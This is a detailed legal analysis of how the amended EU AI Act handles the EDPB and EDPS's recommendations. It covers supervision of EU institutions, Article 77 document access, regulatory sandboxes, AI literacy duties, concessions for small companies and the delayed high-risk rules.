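### AI systems used by EU institutions

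The EDPS supervises AI systems that EU institutions use, and describes itself on its website as the EU's "independent data protection and AI authority". Recital 14 of the Commission's proposal excludes these systems from the AI Office's competence. The Office is part of the Commission, so if it were responsible for them, the Commission would be supervising itself and other EU institutions.

The EDPB and EDPS welcomed the recital's exception for EU institutions but considered it "necessary" to include it in Article 75 as well. The proposed article contained no such exception, and a recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it.

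The legislators confirmed the policy by repeating the exclusion in recital 31, but they did not include it in Article 75 or any other article of the amending Regulation. They also left unchanged Article 74(9), which makes the EDPS the market surveillance authority for EU institutions. The authorities therefore did not get the wording they wanted.

Other provisions make up for most of this. Under Article 3(48), references to national authorities mean the EDPS when an EU institution puts an AI system into service or uses it, as Osborne Clarke's copy shows. Article 75(1) also leaves most deployers outside the AI Office's competence. If the European Medicines Agency uses a commercial chatbot, the EDPS can therefore supervise the agency while the AI Office supervises the developer. Recital 31 could mean that the Office loses competence over any system an EU institution uses, but that would be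 an odd result for a chatbot with millions of other users.

The main difficulty arises when an EU institution develops both the model and the system. If the Commission trained a language model and built a drafting assistant on it for its staff, Article 75(1) read alone would make the Commission its own supervisor, whereas Article 74(9) and recital 31 indicate that the EDPS would supervise it. A court would very probably choose the EDPS because the legislators stated their intention clearly, but one more sentence in Article 75 would have removed the doubt.

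### Requests for documents under Article 77

Fundamental rights bodies often need to know how an AI system works. An equality body investigating complaints about a hiring tool, for example, may want the provider's test results. The original Article 77 let these bodies request AI Act documentation directly from providers and deployers. The Commission proposed routing the requests through market surveillance authorities.

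The EDPB and EDPS welcomed a central point of contact because it would reduce companies' paperwork. If three authorities in one country wanted the same document, the company could send it once. But the EDPB and EDPS warned that an extra step could slow the procedure. They therefore wanted market surveillance authorities to act strictly as an "administrative point of contact", passing on requests without judging whether they were necessary or proportionate.

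That limit matters because the two authorities may disagree about a case. A market surveillance authority may think that an equality body already has enough evidence, or that a request for several years of test results is excessive. If it can refuse for either reason, it influences an investigation under a law it does not enforce. But a contact point with no discretion would have to forward a careless request for thousands of pages. The EDPB and EDPS did not discuss that risk, although a company could presumably still challenge a request that went beyond the law.

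The adopted Article 77 gives fundamental rights bodies access to "any information or documentation" through the market surveillance authority, in an accessible language and a machine-readable format. The authority must grant access without undue delay and, where necessary, obtain the material from the provider or deployer. The phrase "without undue delay" was one of the requests the EDPB and EDPS made in their opinion.

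The legislators did not, however, limit the market surveillance authority to passing on requests. Fundamental rights bodies can get access where it is "necessary for effectively fulfilling their mandates", and the authority must grant it "subject to the conditions specified in this Article". The better reading is probably that the fundamental rights body decides what its work requires, because the article leaves that body's independence intact, but an authority could read the wording as permission to check necessity itself. The EDPB and EDPS had asked for an explicit rule to prevent this kind of dispute.

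The two authorities had more success in protecting their existing powers. Article 77(1) now applies "without prejudice to the competences, tasks, powers and independence" of fundamental rights bodies. Recital 36 adds that these bodies keep any power under other laws to request information directly from companies. A data protection authority can therefore still use Article 58 of the GDPR to demand information from a company that decides how to use personal data or handles them for another organisation.

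The new procedure therefore matters more to bodies with weaker powers, such as an equality body that cannot demand documents under national law. It can also matter to a data protection authority. A company that sells a program to a hospital but never handles the patients' data may fall outside the authority's direct powers under the GDPR, so the authority might need Article 77 to see how the program works.

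The rules for cross-border requests remain vague. The EDPB and EDPS had pointed to Article 61 of the GDPR, which sets out a procedure for authorities in different countries, including a one-month deadline. The adopted text requires authorities to cooperate closely and assist each other but sets no deadline or steps. If a Portuguese equality body needs documents from a provider in Finland, the two countries' authorities will have to work out the details themselves.

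When the AI Office supervises a system, it presumably becomes the contact point too, because Recital 33 gives it the same role and responsibility as a market surveillance authority. But under Article 75a(8), information the Office collects with its investigative powers may be used only for the purposes of the AI Act. It is therefore unclear whether the Office could give a data protection authority inspection findings for use in a GDPR case. Documents it obtains specifically to answer a request under Article 77 should be easier to share, because Article 77 is part of the AI Act.

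### Sandboxes and protection from fines

A company enters a regulatory sandbox for a limited time, under a plan agreed with the supervising authority. The plan sets out the aims, methods and conditions, and may include real-world testing. The company gets advice before it risks a costly mistake, and the authority learns about new technology. Every member state must have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027, on its own or jointly with other member states.

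Article 57(12) also protects participants from some fines. Authorities may not fine a company under the AI Act for infringements in the sandbox if it keeps to the plan and follows their guidance in good faith. The protection extends to another law if the authority responsible for that law actively took part in the supervision and gave guidance on how to comply. The EDPB and EDPS noted that a data protection authority that takes part in this way can lose its power to impose GDPR fines. It can still order a company to stop using the data, and the company remains liable for any damage it causes to others.

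Under this rule, a company could complete a sandbox successfully and still face a GDPR fine if the data protection authority did not take part. An authority that does take part gives up one of its strongest sanctions, so it needs a real say in the supervision.

The Commission's proposal would let the AI Office run an EU-level sandbox for the AI systems under its exclusive competence. Article 57(10) of the AI Act already required national sandboxes to involve data protection authorities, but the EDPB and EDPS found no similar provision for the EU-level sandbox. They asked the legislators to add one and to clarify which data protection authority would be competent.

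The adopted Article 57(3a) meets the first request indirectly, by extending references to national authorities in the chapter on sandboxes to the AI Office "where relevant". The Office must therefore follow Article 57(10), under which "competent data protection authorities" take part in a sandbox's operation and supervise the use of personal data within their powers. Recital 25 confirms this aim for sandboxes in general. A direct sentence about the AI Office would have been clearer, but it is hard to see how the Office could exclude these authorities when a system uses personal data.

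The legislators did not settle which data protection authority is competent. Suppose a company in Paris uses the EU sandbox to test a reading assistant for people with dyslexia, built on its own language model, with users in France, Spain and Estonia. The French data protection authority advises the company on how to store information about the users' dyslexia, and the company follows the advice. It is unclear whether the Spanish authority could still press for a fine if it later considered the advice wrong.

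In an ordinary GDPR case, the French authority would lead, the Spanish one could object and the EDPB could decide between them. Article 57(12) does not specify how the protection from fines fits into this procedure. The EDPB and EDPS wanted this settled in the AI Act itself, because participation limits an authority's powers. The legislators instead left the details to the Commission. Article 58(1)(d) requires it to adopt rules on the "involvement of and supervision by the competent data protection authorities, where relevant". The Commission's draft had mentioned only the tasks of "competent authorities", so the adopted wording is an improvement. But the Commission's rules cannot change how the GDPR divides powers between national authorities, so they may leave the Spanish authority's position unclear.

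The EU sandbox may also help fewer small companies than its supporters expected. The AI Office must give small companies priority, and the EDPB and EDPS welcomed the sandbox partly for their sake, but it is open only to systems covered by Article 75(1). Most small companies build on someone else's model, so they would have to use a national sandbox unless their system is part of a very large platform.

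The legislators also softened a measure that the EDPB and EDPS had welcomed. The Commission proposed requiring national authorities to support joint sandboxes, and the EDPB and EDPS asked only for clarification of how this would work. Under the adopted Article 57(14), authorities "may" support them. The EDPS can still run a separate sandbox for EU institutions and still supervises the AI Office's own use of personal data, including in the Office's sandbox.

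### The roles the EDPB wanted for itself

The EDPB and EDPS asked for the EDPB to have a formal role advising on data protection when an EU sandbox concerns several national authorities, and permanent observer status at the European Artificial Intelligence Board (the AI Board).

The argument for an advisory role is strong in a case like the reading assistant, where three countries' authorities might give the company different advice. The argument for observer status is weaker because the EDPS, which sits on the EDPB, is already an observer on the AI Board under Article 65, so the EDPB probably knows what the Board discusses. But the EDPS cannot speak for the national authorities that enforce the GDPR against companies, and its views may differ from theirs.

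The legislators granted neither request. Article 57 does not mention the EDPB, and the amending Regulation leaves Article 65 unchanged. The AI Board's new rules of procedure, adopted on 18 November 2026, include an elected chair with a two-year term. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) does not mention a seat for the EDPB among the changes.

The EDPB still has other ways to take part. Under Article 65, the AI Board can invite other EU bodies to meetings on matters that concern them. Under the GDPR, a national authority or the Commission can ask the EDPB for an opinion on a question that affects more than one country. These routes could achieve much of what the two authorities wanted, but only if someone makes the invitation or request.

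### A chatbot that leaks health data

Suppose a large AI company with its European headquarters in Dublin offers a chatbot built on its own model. Many people tell it about their illnesses. A fault then exposes parts of these conversations to other users, including the names of 2,000 people in Portugal.

Under the GDPR, the company must normally report the breach to Ireland's data protection authority within 72 hours. It must also tell the people affected if the breach is likely to put them at high risk, as a leak of named health data easily could. The Irish authority leads the investigation and can demand information, order the company to stop using the data and impose a fine. Someone in Portugal can complain to the Portuguese authority, which can object if it finds the Irish draft decision too lenient. If the leak continues and the matter is urgent, the Portuguese authority can take temporary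 measures in Portugal for up to three months.

Under the AI Act, only the AI Office can act against the company over the chatbot. The Portuguese market surveillance authority can send the Office a request, which the Office must answer within four months. That is a long time if the leak is still going on. The Office can act sooner, and can use its powers to request information before it opens a formal investigation.

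It may find little to enforce, however. An ordinary chatbot is usually not a high-risk system, so the Act's robustness and cybersecurity requirements for those systems do not apply. The company must tell people that they are talking to a machine, but that duty does not cover the leak. If the underlying model is among the most capable, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", the company must also protect the model against cyberattacks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. A breach of EU fundamental rights law can count as a serious incident under Article 3(49). But a simple bug in the chatbot's software might not show that the company failed to protect the model. In that case the AI Office could reasonably tell the Portuguese authority that it did not intend to act, and the GDPR would provide the main remedy.

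The responsible authorities change if another organisation uses the chatbot or builds its own system on the same model:

| Who uses the model, and how | Authority for personal data | AI Act authority for the system's provider | AI Act authority for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI company runs its own public chatbot | Irish data protection authority leads | AI Office | AI Office |
| A French hospital uses the company's chatbot to summarise letters | French data protection authority for the hospital | AI Office | French market surveillance authority |
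| An EU agency uses the company's chatbot | EDPS for the agency | AI Office | EDPS |
| An unrelated Spanish firm builds and runs its own chatbot on the model | Spanish data protection authority for the firm | Spanish market surveillance authority | Spanish market surveillance authority |

The hospital's case shows why cooperation matters. The French data protection authority can ask the hospital why it entrusted patients' details to the chatbot and what it did to protect them, but the cause of the leak may lie in software that only the developer can examine. If the developer handles the patients' data on the hospital's behalf, the authority can also demand information from the developer under the GDPR. It might ask the AI Office for relevant documents under Article 77 of the AI Act. If the chatbot were part of a medical device, a national authority would supervise the developer instead of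 the AI Office, because of the exception for Annex I products.

### The promised guidelines on the two laws

The EDPB and the Commission have been preparing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR interact. The conference slides *AI Act and GDPR Interplay* trace the plan to an EDPB statement of December 2024, which called for clarity on the content and enforcement of the two laws.

The expected date of the joint guidelines on the AI Act and the GDPR has slipped several times, and officials have not always agreed on it. In October 2025, Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users to see guidelines on EU AI Act interplay*, reported that the Commission planned guidance on the AI Act and other EU laws from about the third quarter of 2026. In November, Wiewiórowski expected the joint guidelines early in 2026, according to Bertuzzi and Brandstätter (2025), in *Guidelines on EU AI Act and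 GDPR interplay ready early next year*. The opinion of January 2026 gave the date as "later this year". In March, an EU official said that the work would not wait for the amendments to the AI Act and that a draft would follow in the coming months, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments*.

In June, Roccia (2026) wrote in *A view from Brussels* that a draft of the guidelines "could come soon" and that the final version might follow by the end of the year. An EDPB legal officer, Gintarė Pažereckaitė, told a conference in Dublin that the guidelines would cover transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability, with concrete examples. They might also let an organisation combine in one document the GDPR's data protection impact assessment and the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment, which certain deployers of high-risk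 systems must carry out. The amended Article 27 of the AI Act already allows a deployer to reuse relevant parts of the data protection assessment.

None of the topics Pažereckaitė listed concerns the division of powers between authorities, so the guidelines may not explain who decides whether a request under Article 77 is necessary, or which data protection authority's advice counts in an EU sandbox. The EDPB adopted its final guidelines on the GDPR and the DSA in September 2026, but by early December it and the Commission had apparently not published a draft of the guidelines on the AI Act.

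## Staff training and lighter duties for smaller companies

The Commission proposed to free all providers and deployers from the AI Act's duty to make sure that their staff understand AI, and to give mid-sized companies concessions that the Act had reserved for smaller ones. The EDPB and EDPS opposed removing the training duty and had doubts about extending the concessions. The legislators kept a weaker training duty and adopted the concessions.

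### The original duty to ensure AI literacy

Article 3(56) of the AI Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to use AI systems in an informed way and to be aware of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harm. AI literacy has little to do with programming. A recruiter who uses the supermarket chain's ranking program should know roughly what goes into a score, when the score tends to be wrong, and how to overrule it.

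Under the original wording in the European Commission's *Article 4*, providers and deployers had to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff and anyone else operating AI systems on their behalf had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". They had to consider what these people already knew, the setting in which they would use the system, and the people it would affect. The duty applied whatever the risk, so it covered an office that used a chatbot to draft letters. It also extended to contractors, according to CMS's *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance. Companies did not need a certificate and could keep their own training records.

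The duty took effect on 2 February 2025, but national authorities were to start supervising it only on 3 August 2026, according to *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*, a report on the same guidance by the legal blog Inside Privacy.

The penalties were also unclear. In a legal analysis, Cabral (2025) noted that the AI Act's own list of fines did not include breaches of Article 4, and found it strange to create an obligation without a fine for breaching it. Authorities could still use their non-financial powers, and member states could set penalties in national law.

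### Why the Commission preferred encouragement

The Commission proposed that it and the member states should "encourage" companies to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. Companies would no longer have had any duty under Article 4.

The European Commission argued that the duty was ineffective because a "one-size-fits-all solution" did not suit every provider and deployer. It also argued that the duty created an extra burden, particularly for smaller companies. The first argument is weak because the original article told companies to adapt their measures to their staff and circumstances. It was also early to call the duty ineffective, nine months before anyone was due to supervise it.

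The Commission's better argument was that companies were unsure what "sufficient" meant. In September 2025 it surveyed companies that had pledged to follow parts of the AI Act early. About 54% of those that answered the question said this uncertainty had caused them extra costs, although they were already training their staff. But the survey had only 44 responses, and almost half came from companies with more than 750 employees, so it is poor evidence of a burden on small ones.

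The expected saving of EUR 222.75 million a year assumes that each company with at least ten employees that uses AI would save EUR 1,000. The Commission meant this as the cost of complying with Article 4 on top of the training that companies would provide anyway. Some of the money would have gone on paperwork and legal advice, which could be cut with little loss. The rest would have paid for training that companies would drop without the duty, and the Commission put no value on the mistakes that such training might prevent. *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), a critique by the Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank, similarly calls the savings estimates in general "overly simplistic and one-sided".

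The Commission also pointed out that a separate training duty would remain. Article 26(2) requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This duty protects people where the risk is greatest, but it does not cover managers who decide to buy a system or staff who use systems that are not high-risk. The legislators have postponed it along with the other high-risk rules.

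### The authorities' answer

The EDPB and EDPS recommended keeping the duty as it was. They reasoned that people who understand AI can think critically about it and make better decisions, including about personal data. An employee who pastes a customer's medical letter into a public chatbot may break data protection law without realising it, and a policy that staff haven't read will not prevent that.

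The EDPB and EDPS thought that mere encouragement would "significantly soften this obligation and ultimately undermine its very objective". Many companies would train their staff anyway, because they want to use AI well. The argument is convincing for the others, because they are the companies for which a legal duty mainly makes a difference and the least likely to respond to encouragement.

The authorities suggested easing the burden by requiring the Commission and regulators to issue guidance on how to comply. The Commission had published its guidance four months before the survey, but companies were still unsure what the law required. More specific guidance might have helped, but it could not have removed all doubt because the law did not define "sufficient".

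The authorities added that if the legislators kept the new duty on the Commission and member states, it should apply alongside the companies' duty and not replace it.

### What a company must do now

The European Parliament and Council adopted both duties but lowered the standard for companies. Under the new Article 4, providers and deployers must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among the same people as before, but do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The Commission and member states must support these efforts, and the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. The AI Board must adopt recommendations that set common objectives.

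The legislators also changed the reasoning in recital 8. They dropped the Commission's claim that the duty was ineffective and argued instead that "stringent obligations" to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy would not suit every company.

The table shows how the three versions would apply to the supermarket chain and the recruiters who use its ranking program.

| What the chain did | Original Article 4 | Article 4 as proposed | Article 4 as adopted |
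|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the recruiters no training or instructions | At fault | Not at fault | At fault |
| Showed all its staff the same short video about chatbots | Probably at fault | Not at fault | Probably at fault |
| Trained the recruiters on the program, but a few still accept every score without question | Arguable | Not at fault | Not at fault |

The chatbot video would probably still be inadequate, because the chain must take account of the context in which its staff use the system and the people affected. Its recruiters use the system to rank applicants, which the video doesn't cover.

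The third case shows the main difference. Under the original wording, an inspector could have questioned the recruiters and concluded that their understanding was insufficient. The chain would have replied that it had done its best, with some support from the words "to their best extent". Now the inspector has to find fault with the training itself, though if nearly all the recruiters had misunderstood the program, that could still be evidence of poor training. From December 2027, the chain could also breach Article 26(2) if it put someone without the necessary competence in charge of overseeing the program.

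The new wording came into force on 27 July 2026, a week before supervision was due to start, so no national authority had the chance to enforce the original standard.

Some companies now face a larger penalty for breaching the weaker duty. Under Article 75c(4), the AI Office can fine the companies it supervises for breaching any applicable provision of the AI Act, including provisions that aren't in the Act's list of fines. The usual maximum is EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A large AI company that runs a chatbot on its own model could therefore face an EU fine for failing to train its staff, while the supermarket chain could be fined only if national law provides for it.

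### Which companies get lighter duties

The training duty applies to companies of every size, but several other duties are lighter for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). The Commission proposed to extend most of these concessions to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the SME category. The amending Regulation uses the definition of SMEs from a 2003 Commission recommendation and that of small mid-caps from a 2025 one. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, also gives the limits for small mid-caps.

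| Category | Employees | Annual turnover | Balance sheet total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microenterprise | Fewer than 10 | Up to EUR 2 million | Up to EUR 2 million |
| Small enterprise | Fewer than 50 | Up to EUR 10 million | Up to EUR 10 million |
| Medium-sized enterprise | Fewer than 250 | Up to EUR 50 million | Up to EUR 43 million |
| Small mid-cap | Fewer than 750 | Up to EUR 150 million | Up to EUR 129 million |

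A company must stay within the limit on employees and at least one of the two financial limits. The first three categories together make up the SMEs.

The adopted concessions are as follows:

- **Technical documentation (Article 11).** Small mid-caps, like SMEs, may describe a high-risk system on a simplified form that the Commission must draw up. The independent bodies that check some systems before sale must accept the form.
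- **Quality management (Article 17).** Providers of high-risk systems need written procedures for such matters as design, testing, data and incident reports. These must be proportionate to the provider's size, "in particular" if it is an SME or a small mid-cap.
- **Simplified quality management (Article 63).** All SMEs, and no longer just microenterprises, may comply with certain parts of these procedures in a simpler way. Small mid-caps may not, and neither may an SME with partner or linked enterprises, such as a subsidiary of a large group.
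- **Fines (Article 99).** For most infringements, the maximum fine for a small mid-cap is now the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover. SMEs already had this protection.

Small mid-caps also get special consideration in official guidance and priority access to the AI Office's sandbox.

### Fixed costs and growing companies

Some compliance costs are much the same whatever a company's size. The Commission put the cost of documenting one high-risk system and providing information about it at about EUR 8,000. That is 0.8% of annual turnover for a start-up with a turnover of EUR 1 million, but 0.008% for a company with a turnover of EUR 100 million. A start-up may also have no lawyer on its staff, so an engineer may have to fill in the forms instead of improving the product.

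This argument is good for small companies and poor for small mid-caps. The Commission expected the simplified form to save each small mid-cap about EUR 2,000, which will hardly change the plans of a company with hundreds of employees. It estimated that 1,250 of them would benefit, for a total of EUR 2.5 million a year. Even that looks too high. The Commission counted 38,000 small mid-caps, assumed that 41% use AI, and then applied the same shares as in its registration estimate (a third and 10%):

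38,000 × 0.41 × 1/3 × 0.1 ≈ 520

On those figures, the saving would be about EUR 1 million.

The European Commission relied more on an argument about growth. Small mid-caps tend to grow faster and innovate more than SMEs, but a company that outgrows the SME category suddenly faces the rules for large enterprises. If hiring the 250th employee brings new duties, a company may put off hiring. The amendment mostly moves this problem from 250 employees to 750, where companies should find the new duties easier to handle.

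### A small company can harm many people

The EDPB and EDPS objected to using company size, especially headcount, to decide how strict product safety rules should be, citing AI's scalability and autonomy. A company can sell the same software to thousands of customers without hiring many more people, and the software can then assess people without an employee handling each case.

A simple formula shows why headcount can mislead. The expected harm from a faulty system is roughly

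H = N × q × h,

where N is the number of people the system assesses, q is the probability that the fault harms any one of them, and h is the average loss to each person harmed. Suppose a firm with 20 employees sells a hiring tool to 500 employers, each with 1,000 applicants a year. If a fault leads to the wrongful rejection of 1% of applicants, 5,000 people lose a chance of a job. A car manufacturer with 100,000 employees that uses its own tool, with the same fault, on 20,000 applicants would wrongly reject 200. The number of employees at the developer appears nowhere in the formula.

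Turnover is a somewhat better guide, because a company that sells to more customers usually earns more. But a cheap or free product can reach millions of people and bring in little money.

The objection is sound, but most of the concessions do not depend on a small company's system being less dangerous, because they change how a provider documents its work and organises its procedures. The requirements for the system itself, such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight, do not vary with company size. Article 17 also obliges providers of any size to respect "the degree of rigour and the level of protection required" for their systems to comply. That sentence was already in the original AI Act and in the Commission's proposal, so it was not added in response to the two authorities. The Joint Opinion does not mention it, and expresses "concerns" about the approach without asking the legislators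 to delete any particular measure.

In recital 6, the Commission wrote that the measures for small companies "should be extended" to small mid-caps. The European Parliament and Council added the words "where appropriate" and a condition that the extension must safeguard the AI Act's objectives and level of protection.

The authorities' argument applies most clearly to the lower fines, which they did not include in their list of concessions. A small mid-cap with a turnover of EUR 100 million used to risk a fine of up to EUR 15 million for breaching the high-risk rules. Its maximum is now EUR 3 million, however many people the system has harmed. If the firm with 20 employees has a turnover of EUR 2 million, its maximum is EUR 60,000, or EUR 12 for each of the 5,000 rejected applicants. An authority can also order a company to withdraw its system, which may deter a small firm more than the fine.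 For breaches of the AI Act's outright bans, the maximum fine for small mid-caps is still EUR 35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher.

The simplified documentation could also cause problems if the Commission's form requires too little information. For most Annex III systems, no outside body checks the provider's work before sale, so an inspector who later investigates one, such as a hiring tool, may have to start from that form.

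## The postponement of the rules for high-risk systems

The main requirements for high-risk systems start later than they would have under the original AI Act, whatever the size of the provider. The Commission wanted the start date to depend on when standards and guidance were ready, but the legislators chose fixed dates.

### From a movable date to fixed dates

| | Annex III systems, such as hiring tools | Annex I systems, such as medical devices |
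|---|---|---|
| Original start | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Proposed start | 6 months after a Commission decision, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 12 months after a Commission decision, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest |
| Adopted start | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Delay | 16 months | 12 months |

Under the proposal, the Commission would have issued a decision once it considered that companies had enough support to comply. The rules would have applied to hiring tools six months after that decision, or on 2 December 2027 at the latest. If the Commission had issued the decision on 1 October 2026, the rules would have applied from 1 April 2027. If it had issued the decision on 1 July 2027, they would have applied from 2 December 2027, because the six months would have ended in January 2028.

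Companies would have known the latest possible date from the start, but might have learned the actual date only six months before it. A firm planning to launch a hiring tool in spring 2027 could not have known whether the high-risk rules would apply by then. The EDPB and EDPS asked for an assessment of whether a "moveable deadline" would undermine legal certainty.

The European Parliament and Council removed this uncertainty by fixing the start dates at the latest dates the Commission had proposed. This makes the delay as long as it could have been under the proposal, because the rules can no longer start earlier if the standards are ready. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III but not the permission to use sensitive data to counter bias.

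### Systems already on the market

A later start date also permanently exempts more systems. Under Article 111(2), providers and deployers of high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before the rules started have to follow the AI Act only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. The Act's bans still apply to these systems, as do the GDPR and discrimination law. The clause spares companies from rebuilding products they sold lawfully.

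The cut-off was originally 2 August 2026 and is now the date on which the high-risk rules start. Annex III systems that first went on sale in the sixteen months between the two dates can therefore also qualify. For Annex I systems, the most natural reading moves the cut-off back by two years, to a later date, because the old cut-off came a year before their rules were due to start.

Suppose a company first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 and never changes its design, while a competitor first sells a similar tool in January 2028. Under the original cut-off, both would have had to comply. Now the results differ:

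| Situation | Do the high-risk rules apply? |
|---|---|
| November 2027 tool, used by private employers | No |
| A new copy of that tool, sold to another private employer in 2030 | No |
| The same tool after a significant redesign in 2029 | Yes, from the redesign |
| The same tool, if intended for public authorities | Yes, by 2 August 2030 |
| January 2028 tool | Yes, from the first sale |

The new copy sold in 2030 is exempt because the legislators explained in recital 39 that the exemption covers a "type and model" of system. If a provider lawfully put at least one unit on the market before the cut-off, it can keep selling units of the same type and model without extra certification, as long as the design stays the same. A provider could rush to sell one unit in November 2027 and then keep selling the tool under the old rules for years. Employers that buy it would not have the AI Act's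 duties for high-risk systems either, such as assigning a competent person to oversee it.

The exemption lasts only until a significant change, but it is hard to tell what counts as one. Recital 177 of the original Act equates a "significant change" with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly by what the provider foresaw in its first conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the requirements. An exempt tool may never have had such a check. If the company changes the tool's purpose, for example by adapting it to recommend which employees to dismiss, the tool should lose the exemption. It is much less clear whether retraining the tool to correct a bias against older applicants would also end the exemption, and a cautious company might leave the bias alone rather than take that risk.

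How much the later cut-off matters depends on how quickly providers replace their systems. Suppose they launch 100 Annex III systems a month, so that the sixteen-month delay exempts another 1,600. If they significantly change or withdraw a quarter of the remaining systems each year, the number still exempt after t years is

1,600 × 0.75^t,

or about 500 after four years. These figures are invented, but the pattern is realistic for software, which companies seldom leave alone for long. The exemption may last longer for a machine that a hospital buys once and uses for fifteen years, unless the hospital is a public authority.

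The legislators kept the deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. The later cut-off therefore gives authorities and their suppliers two years and eight months, rather than four years, to bring old Annex III systems into line. A system built for benefits offices clearly falls under this deadline. The provider of a hiring tool that sells mostly to shops might argue that it never intended the tool for public authorities, even if a city council has bought it, but that argument would be weak if the provider had advertised to councils.

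### How far the authorities opposed the delay

The EDPB and EDPS wrote that some of the reasons for the delay "might be deemed at least partially objective" and not fully under the Commission's control. But they were "sincerely concerned" about fundamental rights, given how fast AI is developing. They linked this concern to Article 111(2), because a later cut-off would exempt more systems from the rules. They recalled that in their 2021 opinion on the first draft of the AI Act, they had already objected to an exemption for existing systems.

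The EDPB and EDPS asked the legislators to consider whether it would be "appropriate and feasible" to keep the original dates for certain duties, for example on transparency. They also asked everyone involved, and the Commission in particular, to work to keep any delay as short as possible.

The EDPB and EDPS were plainly reluctant about the delay. They raised concerns and asked for limits, but they did not recommend keeping the start date as a whole. Where they opposed a change outright, as with registration and AI literacy, they "recommend maintaining" the existing duty. The Brussels news service Agence Europe headed its report *EDPB and EDPS are clearly opposed to deferring obligations of AI Act*. "Clearly opposed" is a fair description of their view of the exemption for existing systems, but the report's opening sentence, which calls them "more than cautious", is more accurate about the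 delay.

### Two kinds of transparency duty

The authorities' use of transparency as an example is easy to misunderstand, because the AI Act has one set of transparency duties for high-risk systems and another for chatbots and AI-generated content. In the body of the opinion, the authorities refer to the duties in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which concern only high-risk systems. They omit that reference in the executive summary, so someone who reads only the summary could think they mean labels on AI-generated images.

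The provider of a high-risk hiring tool must give employers instructions that explain, among other things, how accurate the tool is and where it may fail. An employer must tell its workers before using a high-risk system at work, and must tell applicants that such a system helps make decisions about them.

The legislators could have kept the original date for the employer's duties, because an employer does not need a technical standard to tell applicants that it uses software to rank applications. They would also have had to bring the classification rules in Article 6 into force on time, so that employers knew which systems counted as high-risk. The provider's duties are harder to separate from the postponed rules, since a company cannot state how accurate its tool is until it has chosen a way to measure accuracy. The legislators made no exception for transparency, so until December 2027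 applicants must rely mainly on the GDPR, which entitles them to know how an employer uses their data but does not always oblige the employer to mention that software ranked them.

Article 50 contains the other transparency duties. People must be able to know that they are talking to a machine, and providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Article 50 is in Chapter IV, so the postponement of the high-risk rules does not affect it. The Article 50 duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026) reports that banks had welcomed the delay for high-risk systems, which include many tools for judging whether people can repay a loan, but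 still had to tell customers about chatbots from August.

The legislators gave extra time only for the marking duty in Article 50(2), and only to providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026. These providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. An image generator on sale in July 2026 could go without marking for four more months, while one launched in September had to mark its images from the first day. The legislators could have set a similar deadline for all old high-risk systems, but they set one only for those intended for public authorities.

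### The case for more time

The Commission gave several reasons for the delay, of which the lack of harmonised standards received the most attention. For example, the AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" but does not specify what level is appropriate for a hiring tool or how to measure it. A standard can turn this requirement into tests engineers can run.

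A company that follows a harmonised standard also gains a legal advantage. Once the European Commission has listed the standard in the Official Journal, the law presumes that a system that meets it satisfies the corresponding requirements. The Commission's *General FAQ* on standards explains that an authority that disagrees then has to disprove compliance. Without a standard, the company must demonstrate compliance on its own, and may have to redo part of the work if a later standard takes a different approach.

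In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The two organisations develop European standards with experts from industry, research and civil society. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a new one of August 2025, according to a timeline by the European Parliament's research service.

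The lack of standards affects some companies much more than others. The provider of a hiring tool carries out its own conformity assessment, so it can sell the tool without a standard, though with less certainty that it complies. The provider of a remote face recognition system may assess its own product only if it applies harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them, common specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to check products. Member states were also late in designating these bodies. With neither a standard nor a notified body, the company might have had no lawful way to put a new system on the market in August 2026, so the case for a delay is very strong for companies like this one.

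Laura Caroli, a former European Parliament adviser who worked on the AI Act, thinks the debate put too much blame on the standards. Caroli points out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that the standards are voluntary and that companies can show compliance in other ways. The law does require an enforcement structure in each member state, and that was not fully in place. Caroli therefore considers the member states' delays the bigger factor.

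This is a useful correction, but the member states' delay in setting up their authorities is a weaker reason to release companies from their duties. A company can comply with a rule before any authority can inspect it, as companies had to do with the original duty to ensure AI literacy. If nobody enforces a costly rule, however, careful companies bear an expense that careless ones avoid. A short postponement can prevent that unfairness if the member states use the time to set up their authorities.

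### The case against the delay

The delay also leaves people assessed by high-risk systems without the rules' protections for longer. The hypothetical firm from the discussion of company size, whose faulty hiring tool wrongly rejects 5,000 applicants a year, would reject about 6,700 during the sixteen-month delay. The high-risk rules would have required the firm to examine its data for bias, keep records and let a person override the tool. They would not have prevented all of these rejections, because a company can follow the rules and still miss a fault. If the tool's design stays the same, Article 111(2) allows the harm to continue after December 2027.

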